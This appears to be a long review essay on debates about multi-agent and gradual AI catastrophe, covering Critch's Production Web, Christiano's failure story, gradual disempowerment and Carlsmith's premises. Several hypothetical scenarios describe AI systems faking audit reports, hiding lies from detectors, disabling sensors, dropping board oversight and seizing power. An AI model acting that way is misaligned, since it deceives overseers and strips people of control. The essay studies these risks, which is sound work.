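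"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" divided the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Self-driving cars would need all four. A car has to understand when an approaching driver wants to cross several lanes, and communicate when it has seen debris on the road. Another car may let it into a lane only if it commits to moving on. An institution could set a price for using busy roads, so that drivers take account of the delays they cause others.

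AI researchers had paid less attention to such problems than to games like chess and Go, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues estimated that when machine learning papers cited multi-agent research, 10 to 15 percent of the citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics papers. Pure conflict is rare outside games, since even countries at war usually share an interest in avoiding the most destructive outcomes.

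Dafoe and colleagues warned that agents could also use cooperative skills to exclude or coerce others. This is a serious problem if the AI systems are misaligned, because research that helps them avoid war with one another could also help them collude against people, which Drexler had wanted to prevent. In the discussion of Critch's 2020 ranking of research areas, Vanessa Kosoy similarly said that if alignment is flawed, it might be better for AIs to be bad at coordination.

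### Would aligned AI solve the problem for us?

In November 2020, Critch published a controversial ranking of ten research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored each area by how much he thought it would reduce the risk of human extinction or something equally bad, and called the scores entirely subjective. Understanding how AI systems reach their outputs and holding AI systems and their makers accountable each got 8 out of 10. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7. Teaching an AI what its user wants and making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions each got only 1.

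Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together, a score of 2. He thought companies would mostly use it to run fleets of machines that interact quickly, and that better cooperation among machines could gradually exclude people.

He gave reliability research a low score because he assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so the research mainly brings the release date forward. Christiano suggested that companies instead weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case the research would also make the released products safer.

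Critch wanted computer scientists to anticipate what the public would demand of AI companies over the next 10 to 30 years. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away than if they already exist. He also pointed out that safety becomes more demanding at scale: if people and AI systems perform some operation a million times, each instance has to be about 99.99994 percent safe to give a 55 percent chance that nothing goes wrong.

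Christiano mainly objected that solving single/single alignment might solve much of the rest. Firms and governments could use aligned AI just as individuals could, and AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies and help negotiate agreements. He agreed that better institutions were extremely important, but did not think computer scientists were the best people to improve them. He asked which remaining problems needed technical research.

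Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's ability to pursue their own aims does not automatically make society healthier. He argued that AI systems also have to fit into society, for example by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users. Otherwise they would create political conflict and competitive pressure. He thought an existential catastrophe would most likely come from problems other than individual systems failing to do what their users or creators want.

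Kosoy's three possible outcomes help separate the two positions. In the first, AI is aligned with nobody and the future contains almost nothing that people value. In the second, it serves a small group that gains absolute power, or several groups that may fight one another. In the third, it serves humanity as a whole. She was not convinced that preventing the second outcome should be the main focus, because that depends on how hard each problem is and whether people will solve the first problem anyway. Christiano asked how the second outcome would come about, and how technical research would prevent it if the group in power did not want to share.

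The bargaining example shows why alignment may not be enough. A and B could each be perfectly aligned with their own governments and still start a war. But the example also partly supports Christiano's view, since aligned systems could give both governments better estimates, help them check each other's promises and propose a settlement. Whether this would work depends on how well AI advises people about conflict compared with how quickly it gives them new weapons and reasons to hurry. Neither Critch nor Christiano had an estimate of how the two compare.

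### From agendas to current research

The agendas soon drew on one another. In *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, the Center on Long-Term Risk cited both ARCHES and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* as evidence that more cooperative AI would be valuable even to people not especially worried about cosmic suffering.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in 2025 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research in the field, Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude against the interests of others. They also identify seven factors that make these failures more likely, including unequal information, an inability to make credible commitments, and goals or abilities that emerge only when agents act as a group. Collusion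 is more prominent here than in Clifton's agenda, which mainly concerned conflict.

CLR's later agenda concentrates on *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. A surrogate goal is one example. Another is an agreement between A and B to hold a simulated war instead of a real one if their talks fail. The winner would take all 100 units instead of 70, so A would expect to receive 70 units instead of 49, and B would expect 80 instead of 56. These expectations can't both be right, but each side would prefer the simulation to a real war.

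Simulating a conflict is safer than fighting it, which might tempt both sides to demand more. CLR therefore wants agents to bargain as if failing to agree would still be as harmful as before. An agent may also refuse to take part if it suspects that the other has raised its demands because it expects a simulation.

A reader asked CLR why powerful AIs would not work this out for themselves, a question much like Christiano's. CLR agreed that they probably would, but worried that people or earlier AI systems might rule out the option by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR plans to test AI models for similar mistakes, and says the models it has tried were mostly poor at reasoning about these bargains, even when it gave them a lot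 of background.

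## Stories of extinction without a single culprit, 2021

In March 2021, Critch returned to the machine economy described in ARCHES. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person, organization or machine is the cause.

He wanted readers to look past the characters in these stories to what he called a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP), a social process that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front, who tend to choose the route, can swap places with those behind without changing where the group ends up.

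Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere might be easier than keeping just one of the walkers away from the restaurant. Critch thought some dangers from AI were similar. Aligning or shutting down one system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all of them face. He did not think every RAAP was bad. For example, he supported a proposal for regulators to compete in a kind of market, because this could help regulation keep up with technology.

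### The Production Web

The main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies use it to build management assistant software, which analyzes a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly and settle disputes. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

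The most automated companies make deals faster than the others and increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside companies. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

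Each company now roughly maximizes production in its own industry. Its real objectives are hard to interpret because they are encoded in a large network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business early in the boom. Very cheap goods are abundant. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. The companies are also hard to take to court, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are doing very well.

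By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, nobody can stop the factories. The companies no longer need to please people, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines do not, and humanity dies out.

Critch then wrote other versions of the story, with different actors but the same ending. In one, coding assistants replace engineers first, and software that makes management decisions comes later. In another, some banks automate themselves to avoid losing the companies' business, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose their importance. When people ask for a shutdown,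 governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch attributed this to competitive pressure, which acts as a control loop, correcting departures from its course. If one bank refuses to automate, its customers move to one that has automated, and if one country imposes strict rules, companies build their factories elsewhere. As long as someone automates, it therefore matters little who does so first.

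A reader who admired the post doubted that competition was so reliable, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against a product. The variants don't settle this, because Critch wrote them all to reach the same ending. They illustrate what a robust process would look like without showing that the economy works that way.

### The flash war and the fast economy

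Two further stories happen much faster. In the "flash war", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In one version, they set their systems to answer any perceived attack with total annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In the other, people watch the screens and have public orders to retaliate, and a false alarm misleads them into a war that also kills everyone.

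More accurate detectors would make such a war less likely. But the accident is fatal only because both countries have promised to answer a threat with annihilation, which is an example of structural risk. Critch thought a slow war was perhaps less likely to cause extinction, since it would leave more time to make peace. A slow war could still cause extinction if each side reluctantly kept building deadlier robots to hunt the other's citizens.

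The second fast story is a version of the Production Web that takes little more than a year. A fictional company called CoinMart releases free bargaining software to get people to use its new digital currency. Developers use the software to build *decentralized autonomous organizations* (DAOs), which are businesses run by software without human managers. These DAOs look for profitable deals on the web, arrange them by email and take a cut.

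There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict the behavior of human institutions very reliably. Some run anonymous news sites, where they leak true information when doing so makes companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

One rich DAO then buys control of large property companies and starts giving away solar-powered houses. Each team of ten carpenters, helped by robots, builds a house in six hours. Together the teams build 10,000 houses a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the year. House prices fall, so the DAO gives many homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage them from asking for regulation. Some officials worry, but DAOs seem so beneficial that governments are slow to act. At the start of the second year, after armed drones have visited some national leaders, a DAO persuades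 every nuclear power to give up its weapons, and the public celebrates.

Three DAOs now begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until it runs out of resources. If each one built five others in a day and then shut down, a single factory would lead to nearly ten million on the tenth day. One DAO expands faster than the others, but the three avoid war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Each fortifies its sector in case the others attack later. Humans die out as they do in the slower versions.

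### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch offered two explanations for such an extinction. In one, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none mainly responsible. In the other, competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people from controlling the world, and then from existing. He considered the explanations compatible, much as biology and chemistry can both describe a human body.

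The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents are the problem, developers should make sure that each one strongly prefers not to marginalize or kill people. If the pressure is the problem, governments and companies should reduce it to a tolerable level and cooperate more with one another. Critch thought both remedies were valuable and arguably necessary, but that technical researchers who worried about extinction had neglected the second. He admitted that someone would first have to work out how much competition was tolerable in each industry.

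### When would an aligned firm turn on its shareholders?

Several readers thought Critch had described an ordinary failure of alignment. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the management assistants and DAOs did not share their users' goals. Christiano asked when an aligned firm would act against its shareholders' interests. A firm whose AI worked for its owners would also automate, join the production web and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition explains why the firm produces so much, but not why its owners stop receiving the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure it for people as to secure electricity for factories.

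Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive. At first, it meets the board regularly so the directors can correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals are dropping theirs. The AI warns the directors that it will serve them less well without the meetings, but they tell it to drop them anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, and in his example each firm gives up some of it to stay in business. Competition can therefore defeat firms whose AI served them well at first.

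Christiano thought this AI was plainly misaligned. He argued that if it keeps the directors happy with each decision while moving further from what they want, it is doing exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. A faithful AI could act quickly without supervision and still hand over the profits when the owners asked for them.

Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how hard the meetings were. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the boards were choosing speed over an easy precaution. If correcting it took as much work as a large part of its original training, Christiano's description was more accurate.

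Christiano also doubted that firms or countries that looked after people would lose the competition, because he thought this would cost very little. He estimated that if most of the economy reinvested 99 percent of its income, while one group reinvested 95 percent and spent the rest on human needs, the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the percentage of income reinvested, the loss is only about a third. But a group that reinvested 50 percent would keep only about 1 percent of its original share, so his argument holds only if human needs take up a small part of income.

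Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried that in the early years a culture that cared only about efficiency could develop inside a country that still cared about people. That culture would give the country an advantage over its rivals, who would then copy it. He added that groups with simple, shared goals might cooperate better than groups with complicated human values. Christiano asked why American and Chinese manufacturers, for instance, would share their methods when a firm that gave its knowledge away would lose money. Critch replied that highly automated companies would be better at finding mutually beneficial deals. That is plausible, but this skill would help any firm that had it, including one that still served its shareholders.

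Carl Shulman objected that governments were missing from this picture. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year, China produced more than $14 trillion, and both sides had intervened in companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about the danger, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought a bargain was feasible because so few governments would have to agree. He conceded that the two sides might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that his argument would fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

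A reader answered Shulman with a version of the flash war in which leaders overestimate their military AI. The systems honestly advise both sides to make binding threats, and the war moves too quickly for anyone to step in. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to run such a war should be able to forecast how it might end. He thought reasonably good alignment of individual systems would remove most of the risk.

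Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that humanity would go extinct this century through a race in which two or more cultures gradually gave up control of their technology. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 percent.

Christiano and Kosoy were right about the stories as Critch first told them, since the companies in the Production Web pursue goals that their owners never chose. Critch's later example is harder to dismiss, because the directors choose to ignore a warning. It shows how competition could lead people to accept worse alignment than they could have had, but not that a firm with a thoroughly aligned AI would lose.

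### A world that only looks safe

Christiano had written his own failure story some months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021) assumes that alignment is harder and that society handles AI more competently than he expected. In an "outer" alignment failure, systems faithfully pursue what their training rewards, but the training rewards the wrong thing. The story develops the idea from his 2019 exchange with Shulman that a video could look fine while something terrible was happening.

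Machine learning systems run factories, choose investments and design drones. People soon can't judge a factory design or a battle plan, so they judge the results, and some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory conspires with its auditors to report income that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy fakes the messages coming out of it to make everything seem to be going well.

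People respond sensibly. They penalize a system when a fraud comes to light later, audit the auditors, and watch each place with satellites and hundreds of cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that will eventually look bad. When criminals start to use drones for theft and kidnapping, new rules make the attacks traceable. Nobody understands how the rules work, but the attacks stop. Treaties also seem to work, since nobody is dying.

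Some people remain frightened, and at first they could still shut the factories down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People also train AI watchdogs to warn of hidden dangers. The watchdogs always find something alarming, while other auditors always find that all is well, and people can't tell which to believe. In the end, machines disable the sensors faster than anyone can notice, seize the data centres and fill the records with good news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

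Christiano set the story in a world that goes from somewhat strange to completely transformed in about three years, which he thought was a bit fast. With more time, people might solve the problem. He also doubted that society would be as competent as it is in the story, and he could imagine civilization breaking down much earlier amid fraud and quarrels.

Christiano's story is similar to Critch's, but the two explain the disaster differently. In the comments, Christiano said that every machine in his story is misaligned, because each one seeks outcomes that people will approve of afterwards, whether or not they are good. Better coordination would have helped, especially an agreement to slow down, but his characters already coordinate fairly well and still lose. In Critch's stories, each AI satisfies the people who deploy it well enough to stay in use, and the disaster comes mainly from those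 people's failure to reach a bargain with one another.

Rohin Shah thought both failures made the stories plausible, and that neither story would be very plausible if people eliminated or greatly reduced either failure. He guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but thought it mattered more which problem interested them.

Kokotajlo asked why the AI systems in Christiano's story seemed to be on the same side. Christiano replied that they compete all the time, usually in ordinary ways, such as when the marketing systems of two burger chains compete for customers. But many of them would benefit if people believed that everything was fine, and he had no firm view on whether they would need to coordinate to create that belief. This partly answers Ngo's question about why systems with different interests would all turn against people at once, since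 in this story they have been trained towards the same kind of deception.

Another reader asked why an inspection system would not earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that the plot would have to involve things so complicated that people could not see the danger even when someone pointed it out. He acknowledged this was one of the more pessimistic parts of the story.

### Who could stop the factories?

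At the end of Critch's stories, the factories are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that people can't stop them. Of these three traits, only the defences are a military advantage. People's dependence on the factories could protect the factories even from an army strong enough to destroy them, because doing so would also cut off its own country's food and power.

Critch did not explain why the factories in the slower versions have defences. In the DAO story, the three organizations fortify their sectors against one another. Their rivalry keeps any one of them from ruling the world, but it also leads them to build weapons and defences that people cannot overcome.

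None of the three DAOs has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) on its own, since none is sure of defeating the other two. But together they decide how to divide the whole planet, and no human can overrule them, so as a group they come close to meeting Bostrom's definition of a DSA.

The Production Web is a less clear case because its companies have no common plan and never decide to dominate anyone, which makes it hard to say who holds the advantage. But by the end, their advantage over humanity is just as complete. The order of events is also different. Bostrom's AI becomes strong enough to take over the world and then does so, whereas Critch's companies already run most of the economy before anyone asks whether people could take it back.

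### Collapse or disempowerment

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh made a related distinction between a *decisive* hypothesis, in which a sudden large-scale event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos and messages have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. A healthy society might manage any one of these problems, but together they could turn a blackout or a bank failure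 into a much wider breakdown.

Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" to describe how suddenly a catastrophe happens, while in "decisive strategic advantage" the word describes how strong someone is. A gradual catastrophe can still involve that kind of strength, as in Critch's Production Web, which develops over years and ends with machines that nobody can stop. The kind of collapse Kasirzadeh described doesn't require any AI to be stronger than humanity, so it departs much further from Bostrom's argument. But it is then less obvious why the damage would be permanent, since there need not be an AI stopping the survivors from rebuilding.

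In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could slowly lose control without a collapse. They argued that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because these institutions need them. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has little reason to represent them, and AI could make it harder for them to organize by giving the state much more influence over what they read and believe. As AI replaces people in one part of society, they lose power to protect their position in the others. The institutions might keep working very efficiently but no longer serve people. Kulveit and colleagues thought this could end in human extinction and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

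*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts these two accounts in one category, as unintentional risks that involve many agents and have no single defining event. Its example is a chain in which AI takes over people's jobs until they can't afford to survive. This category leaves out an important difference between the accounts. More resilient institutions would help against the collapse Kasirzadeh described, but could make disempowerment worse if they resisted reform.

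Kulveit and colleagues also gave a new answer to Christiano's question about the aligned firm, arguing that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough. One of them later explained that most AI systems work for companies, governments and other organizations, which serve people much less faithfully than they appear to. In 2021, a reader of Critch's post had similarly pointed out that raising a firm's share price does not necessarily benefit its shareholders. An AI could therefore be aligned with a firm and still help to disempower people.

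### Replies in 2025 and 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz took up the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). He called it the "Phase 2" problem, which remains after people have survived Phase 1 by solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse. He also warned that "gradual" might mean only a few years, as in a slow takeoff.

Others found the process hard to picture. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed the starving instead of building gold statues for AI gods. The commenter admitted that these doubts were far from conclusive. One of the paper's authors has since given a partial answer, which is that governments would be unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organize an effective protest. This explains how a state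 could keep its power once it had stopped responding to its citizens, but not why voters would let it get that far.

In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another co-author said that people might fail to solve their shared problems even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative. He was not certain, and thought it depended on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. In his example, small states in an arms race each have a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to commit to threats first. A weaker state might also reject a complicated deal for fear of losing its power later. Critch and Christiano had the same disagreement, which is still unresolved.

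Alignment could also erode through choices that people make knowingly. One participant in the debate imagined an aligned AI that offers to build a more capable successor but warns that it has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. Someone under pressure from competitors might accept. After seven such handovers, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48 percent. This resembles the case of the board that cancels its meetings. The AI is honest at every step until one of the gambles fails.

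Some critics accepted part of the argument. One expected AI to be aligned well enough to prevent outrageous lying, and thought power was more likely to end up with a few people than to be lost by everyone. Another participant noted that most citizens of a democracy already can't make a particular company switch off a data centre, even if a majority wants it off. A claim that AI is taking away people's control therefore has to compare the future with the limited control they have now.

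Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argued that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group described feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so their societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people respond to what they believe a technology will do, just as depositors who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it. He proposed the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, perhaps before any exists. People might organize against AI, countries might take different paths, and some trends might reverse.

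This is a fair objection to any forecast that simply extends present trends, but less so to Kasirzadeh's. She allowed for temporary recoveries and described citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more surveillance. In Critch's stories, too, people demand a shutdown and officials try to regulate, but they fail because of competition between countries, free houses and the fear of civil war. Jedlička gave good reasons to expect a fight but did not show that people would win it, and a violent struggle over AI could also be a catastrophe.

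## How researchers classified and measured the change, 2019 to 2021

While Critch and Christiano were describing worlds with many AI systems, other researchers were studying how the arguments for AI risk had changed. They asked which premises people had dropped, and whether it was a bad sign that the conclusion had stayed the same.

### Which premises people dropped

Tom Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published it in May 2019. He identified three features of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: it was about alignment, it assumed a discontinuity, and it concluded that an *existential catastrophe* (an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential) was likely. He then sorted the newer arguments by which of these features they lacked.

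Christiano and Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, no longer relied on a discontinuity in AI progress but still focused on alignment. They argued that human values would gradually lose their influence unless people solved alignment before advanced AI spread through the economy. Adamczewski could not tell whether they would consider this outcome an existential catastrophe.

Other writers had also dropped alignment, and worried instead that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. None of these dangers depends on a sudden jump, but Adamczewski thought they would rarely be existential. Rohin Shah added that it was unclear why these dangers applied to AI in particular, rather than to any important technology.

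Adamczewski's main complaint was that the newer arguments were much less detailed than Bostrom's. He also found it hard to tell which arguments motivated people in the field, and he wanted them to say so, partly because sceptics might otherwise spend time refuting an argument that nobody relied on.

Readers objected that the division was too neat. One noted that a person could think a discontinuity unlikely and still plan for it, because so much was at stake. Another observed that some early worries, such as whether an AI would keep its values when it rewrote itself, had nothing to do with speed. The newer worry about arms races, however, depends on people expecting that a sudden jump will reward whoever moves first.

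Richard Ngo had attempted a similar sorting in January 2019, after a conference where people gave surprisingly varied reasons for working on AI safety. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* lists six:

1. A superintelligent AI that maximizes the wrong goal would improve itself very quickly, seize control and leave little of what people value.
2. Even if people knew exactly what goal they wanted an AI to have, they would not know how to give it that goal.
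3. AI built with ordinary methods could come to run the economy. Competition would stop people from slowing down, and its decisions would become too complicated for them to correct.
4. No human can be trusted with absolute power, or to keep acceptable values for a billion years, so an AI that faithfully served one person could still ruin the future.
5. People could misuse AI or make terrible mistakes with it, even if it always did what they asked.
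6. AI will affect the world so much that it is worth trying to steer it. In the stronger version of this argument, humans become the second most intelligent species on the planet and lose control of their future.

Only the argument about maximizers requires capability to rise very quickly. Ngo took the argument about ordinary methods from Christiano, and the one about human fallibility largely from Wei Dai.

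### What a change of argument shows

Ngo thought this variety was weak evidence against the arguments. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe, especially if the belief matters to their social group.

He also gave a reason not to make too much of this, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. In the 1930s, someone worried about nuclear weapons might have feared deliberate use, an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability. A movement against nuclear weapons could have been just as divided about its reasons and still been right to worry.

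In a reply, David Moss wrote that it is suspicious if people lose confidence in their reason for a belief and then find another, but less suspicious if several reasons supported the belief all along. The two cases can look alike from outside, and he noted that a powerful agent could well be dangerous in several ways at once. Ngo agreed that the evidence was weak, but said that some changes did not fit the less suspicious explanation. For example, newer researchers tended to think an intelligence explosion less likely, although it had been a key part of the original argument.

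Wei Dai objected that many of the supposedly new arguments were old. Yudkowsky's early proposals, for example, had already tried to allow for human fallibility. Dai also said that early researchers wanted a singleton partly because they feared a competitive multipolar world might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes. If he remembered correctly, some of them saw a single dominant AI as both a danger and a remedy for the danger Critch later described.

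Ngo then suggested three explanations for the change. Newcomers might have disagreed with the original arguments and developed their own, the original proponents might have changed their minds, or readers might have misunderstood what the early writers most wanted to stress. He doubted that any one of these explained the whole change. He counted the first two, but not the third, as slight evidence against the importance of AI safety.

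Dai answered that people change their minds in any important field, and that he saw no more of it here than he would expect. Ngo replied that he had found more than he had expected, so he had to lower his confidence a little. For example, if such a change happens in 60 percent of fields whose main worry is sound and 80 percent of fields whose main worry is mistaken, someone who starts at even odds that the worry is sound should drop to about 43 percent on learning of the change. Dai accepted the reasoning once he understood it this way.

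Another commenter thought that progress in AI had reduced the emphasis on self-improvement. When taking over the world seemed to require 500 separate mental abilities, people assumed that an AI would have to build most of them itself. If five are enough, developers can build them directly, and self-improvement is no longer necessary to explain how the system becomes dangerous.

The same dispute came up elsewhere when one sceptic asked why researchers would change their arguments if the old ones were sound. He accepted that some new work, such as that on *inner alignment*, the problem that an AI can learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it on, refined the original case. But he could not fit Christiano's "whimper" into Bostrom's model. His opponent replied that describing a new problem does not show that the old ones were imaginary.

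The reply is correct, but it doesn't establish that there would be a discontinuity. Christiano and others had argued directly against a sudden jump, so part of the old case had lost support because of arguments rather than fashion. Whether the conclusion still holds depends on the newer arguments.

### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had spent an unusual amount of time checking the older case for AI risk. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), he said that it relied heavily on vague concepts such as "optimization power" and on simple thought experiments. He also doubted that one system would make a massive jump in capability. If AI improves gradually, the first system able to do everything a person can do will probably already be far better than people at most tasks, and it will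 appear in a world full of other very capable systems.

He questioned the idea that human preferences are too subtle for machines to learn. Developers can train a system to recognize a face even though they can't write down exactly what one looks like, and he saw no obvious reason why preferences should be different.

Garfinkel also disputed the use of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis to predict that AI would seek power. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one window open, but that is no reason to predict that aeroplanes will fly with open windows. Likewise, a forecast about AI has to consider how people choose among the possible designs. The comparison is less reassuring if an AI might hide its goals, since anyone can spot an open window before take-off.

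Philosophers still disagree about this part of the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes a strong enough version.

Garfinkel was also dissatisfied with the state of the newer arguments. He disagreed with much of the detailed work, and the ideas he found more plausible existed mainly in a few recent blog posts. He said that if the whole case depended on those posts, he would not feel comfortable urging people to spend millions of dollars or change careers. He still supported more work on AI safety because the risks were plausible and few people were studying them.

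### Would gradual progress leave time to fix AI?

Garfinkel thought gradual change would help people prepare. Like Shah, he expected weaker systems to fail first, so developers would learn what the problems were. He did not think this guaranteed a solution. People can see a problem coming and still handle it badly, as they have with climate change, but he thought they were much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

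The sceptic who asked why the arguments had changed went further, thinking that every existential danger from AI would have a smaller version in weaker systems. If people ignored the smaller version, it would cause a minor disaster, which would make them more careful next time.

Shah was not satisfied with the answer that people could fix misalignment early on, arguing that an obvious fault can still be hard to repair. An early system might also be "aligned enough" to be useful at its level of ability, so people would keep using it. For example, a company might know that its AI accountant sometimes hides mistakes but keep using it because it saves far more money than it loses. The same fault would be much more serious in a later system that ran the company.

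Shah nevertheless expected people to cope. He admitted that this expectation came mostly from a general faith in humanity, since nobody had a good explanation of why the problem would not arise or how people would solve it in time.

One reader imagined years or decades of worsening accidents, with bitter political arguments about each one. Some countries might ban the research while others sped it up in the hope that smarter systems would be easier to align. He was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but less sure about anything faster.

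The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed reply in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He agreed that people would probably see "warning shots", in which weak systems try to deceive them or gain power and fail, but gave several reasons why these might not be enough. If developers penalize an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will catch, so bad behaviour could become rarer even though nobody has solved the underlying problem. An AI that understands why power is useful may also soon understand the consequences of being caught, leaving very little time in which it would make clumsy attempts.

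Even if everyone responsible understood the danger, somebody else might still go ahead. Carlsmith also used climate change as an example, but drew a gloomier lesson from it than Garfinkel did. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and emissions were still a growing problem in 2021. Gradual progress gives people a chance to fix AI, but how much that helps depends on how hard alignment is and how many developers have to cooperate.

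### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith wanted to set out the whole case for catastrophe so that people could say exactly where they disagreed. He considered AI systems that he called APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and accurately model how gaining power would affect those plans.

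He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier premises were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
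| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith based the first probability on forecasts of AI progress. His main doubt about the second premise was that collections of specialized systems might perform most of the work, which is close to what Drexler had predicted.

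The third premise does not require developers to release an obviously dangerous AI. Carlsmith compared the problem to breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees would design vaccines and winning business strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more of both. During a pandemic, someone would ask them for a vaccine. People who refused their help would fall behind, and the chimpanzees would gradually gain more opportunities to take over. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of only 40 percent because training against visible power-seeking might work quite well and decision-makers would have reasons not to use a system they did not trust.

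On the fourth premise, he expected warning shots and the fear of huge losses to restrain many companies. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation and thought the least careful developers would put pressure on the rest.

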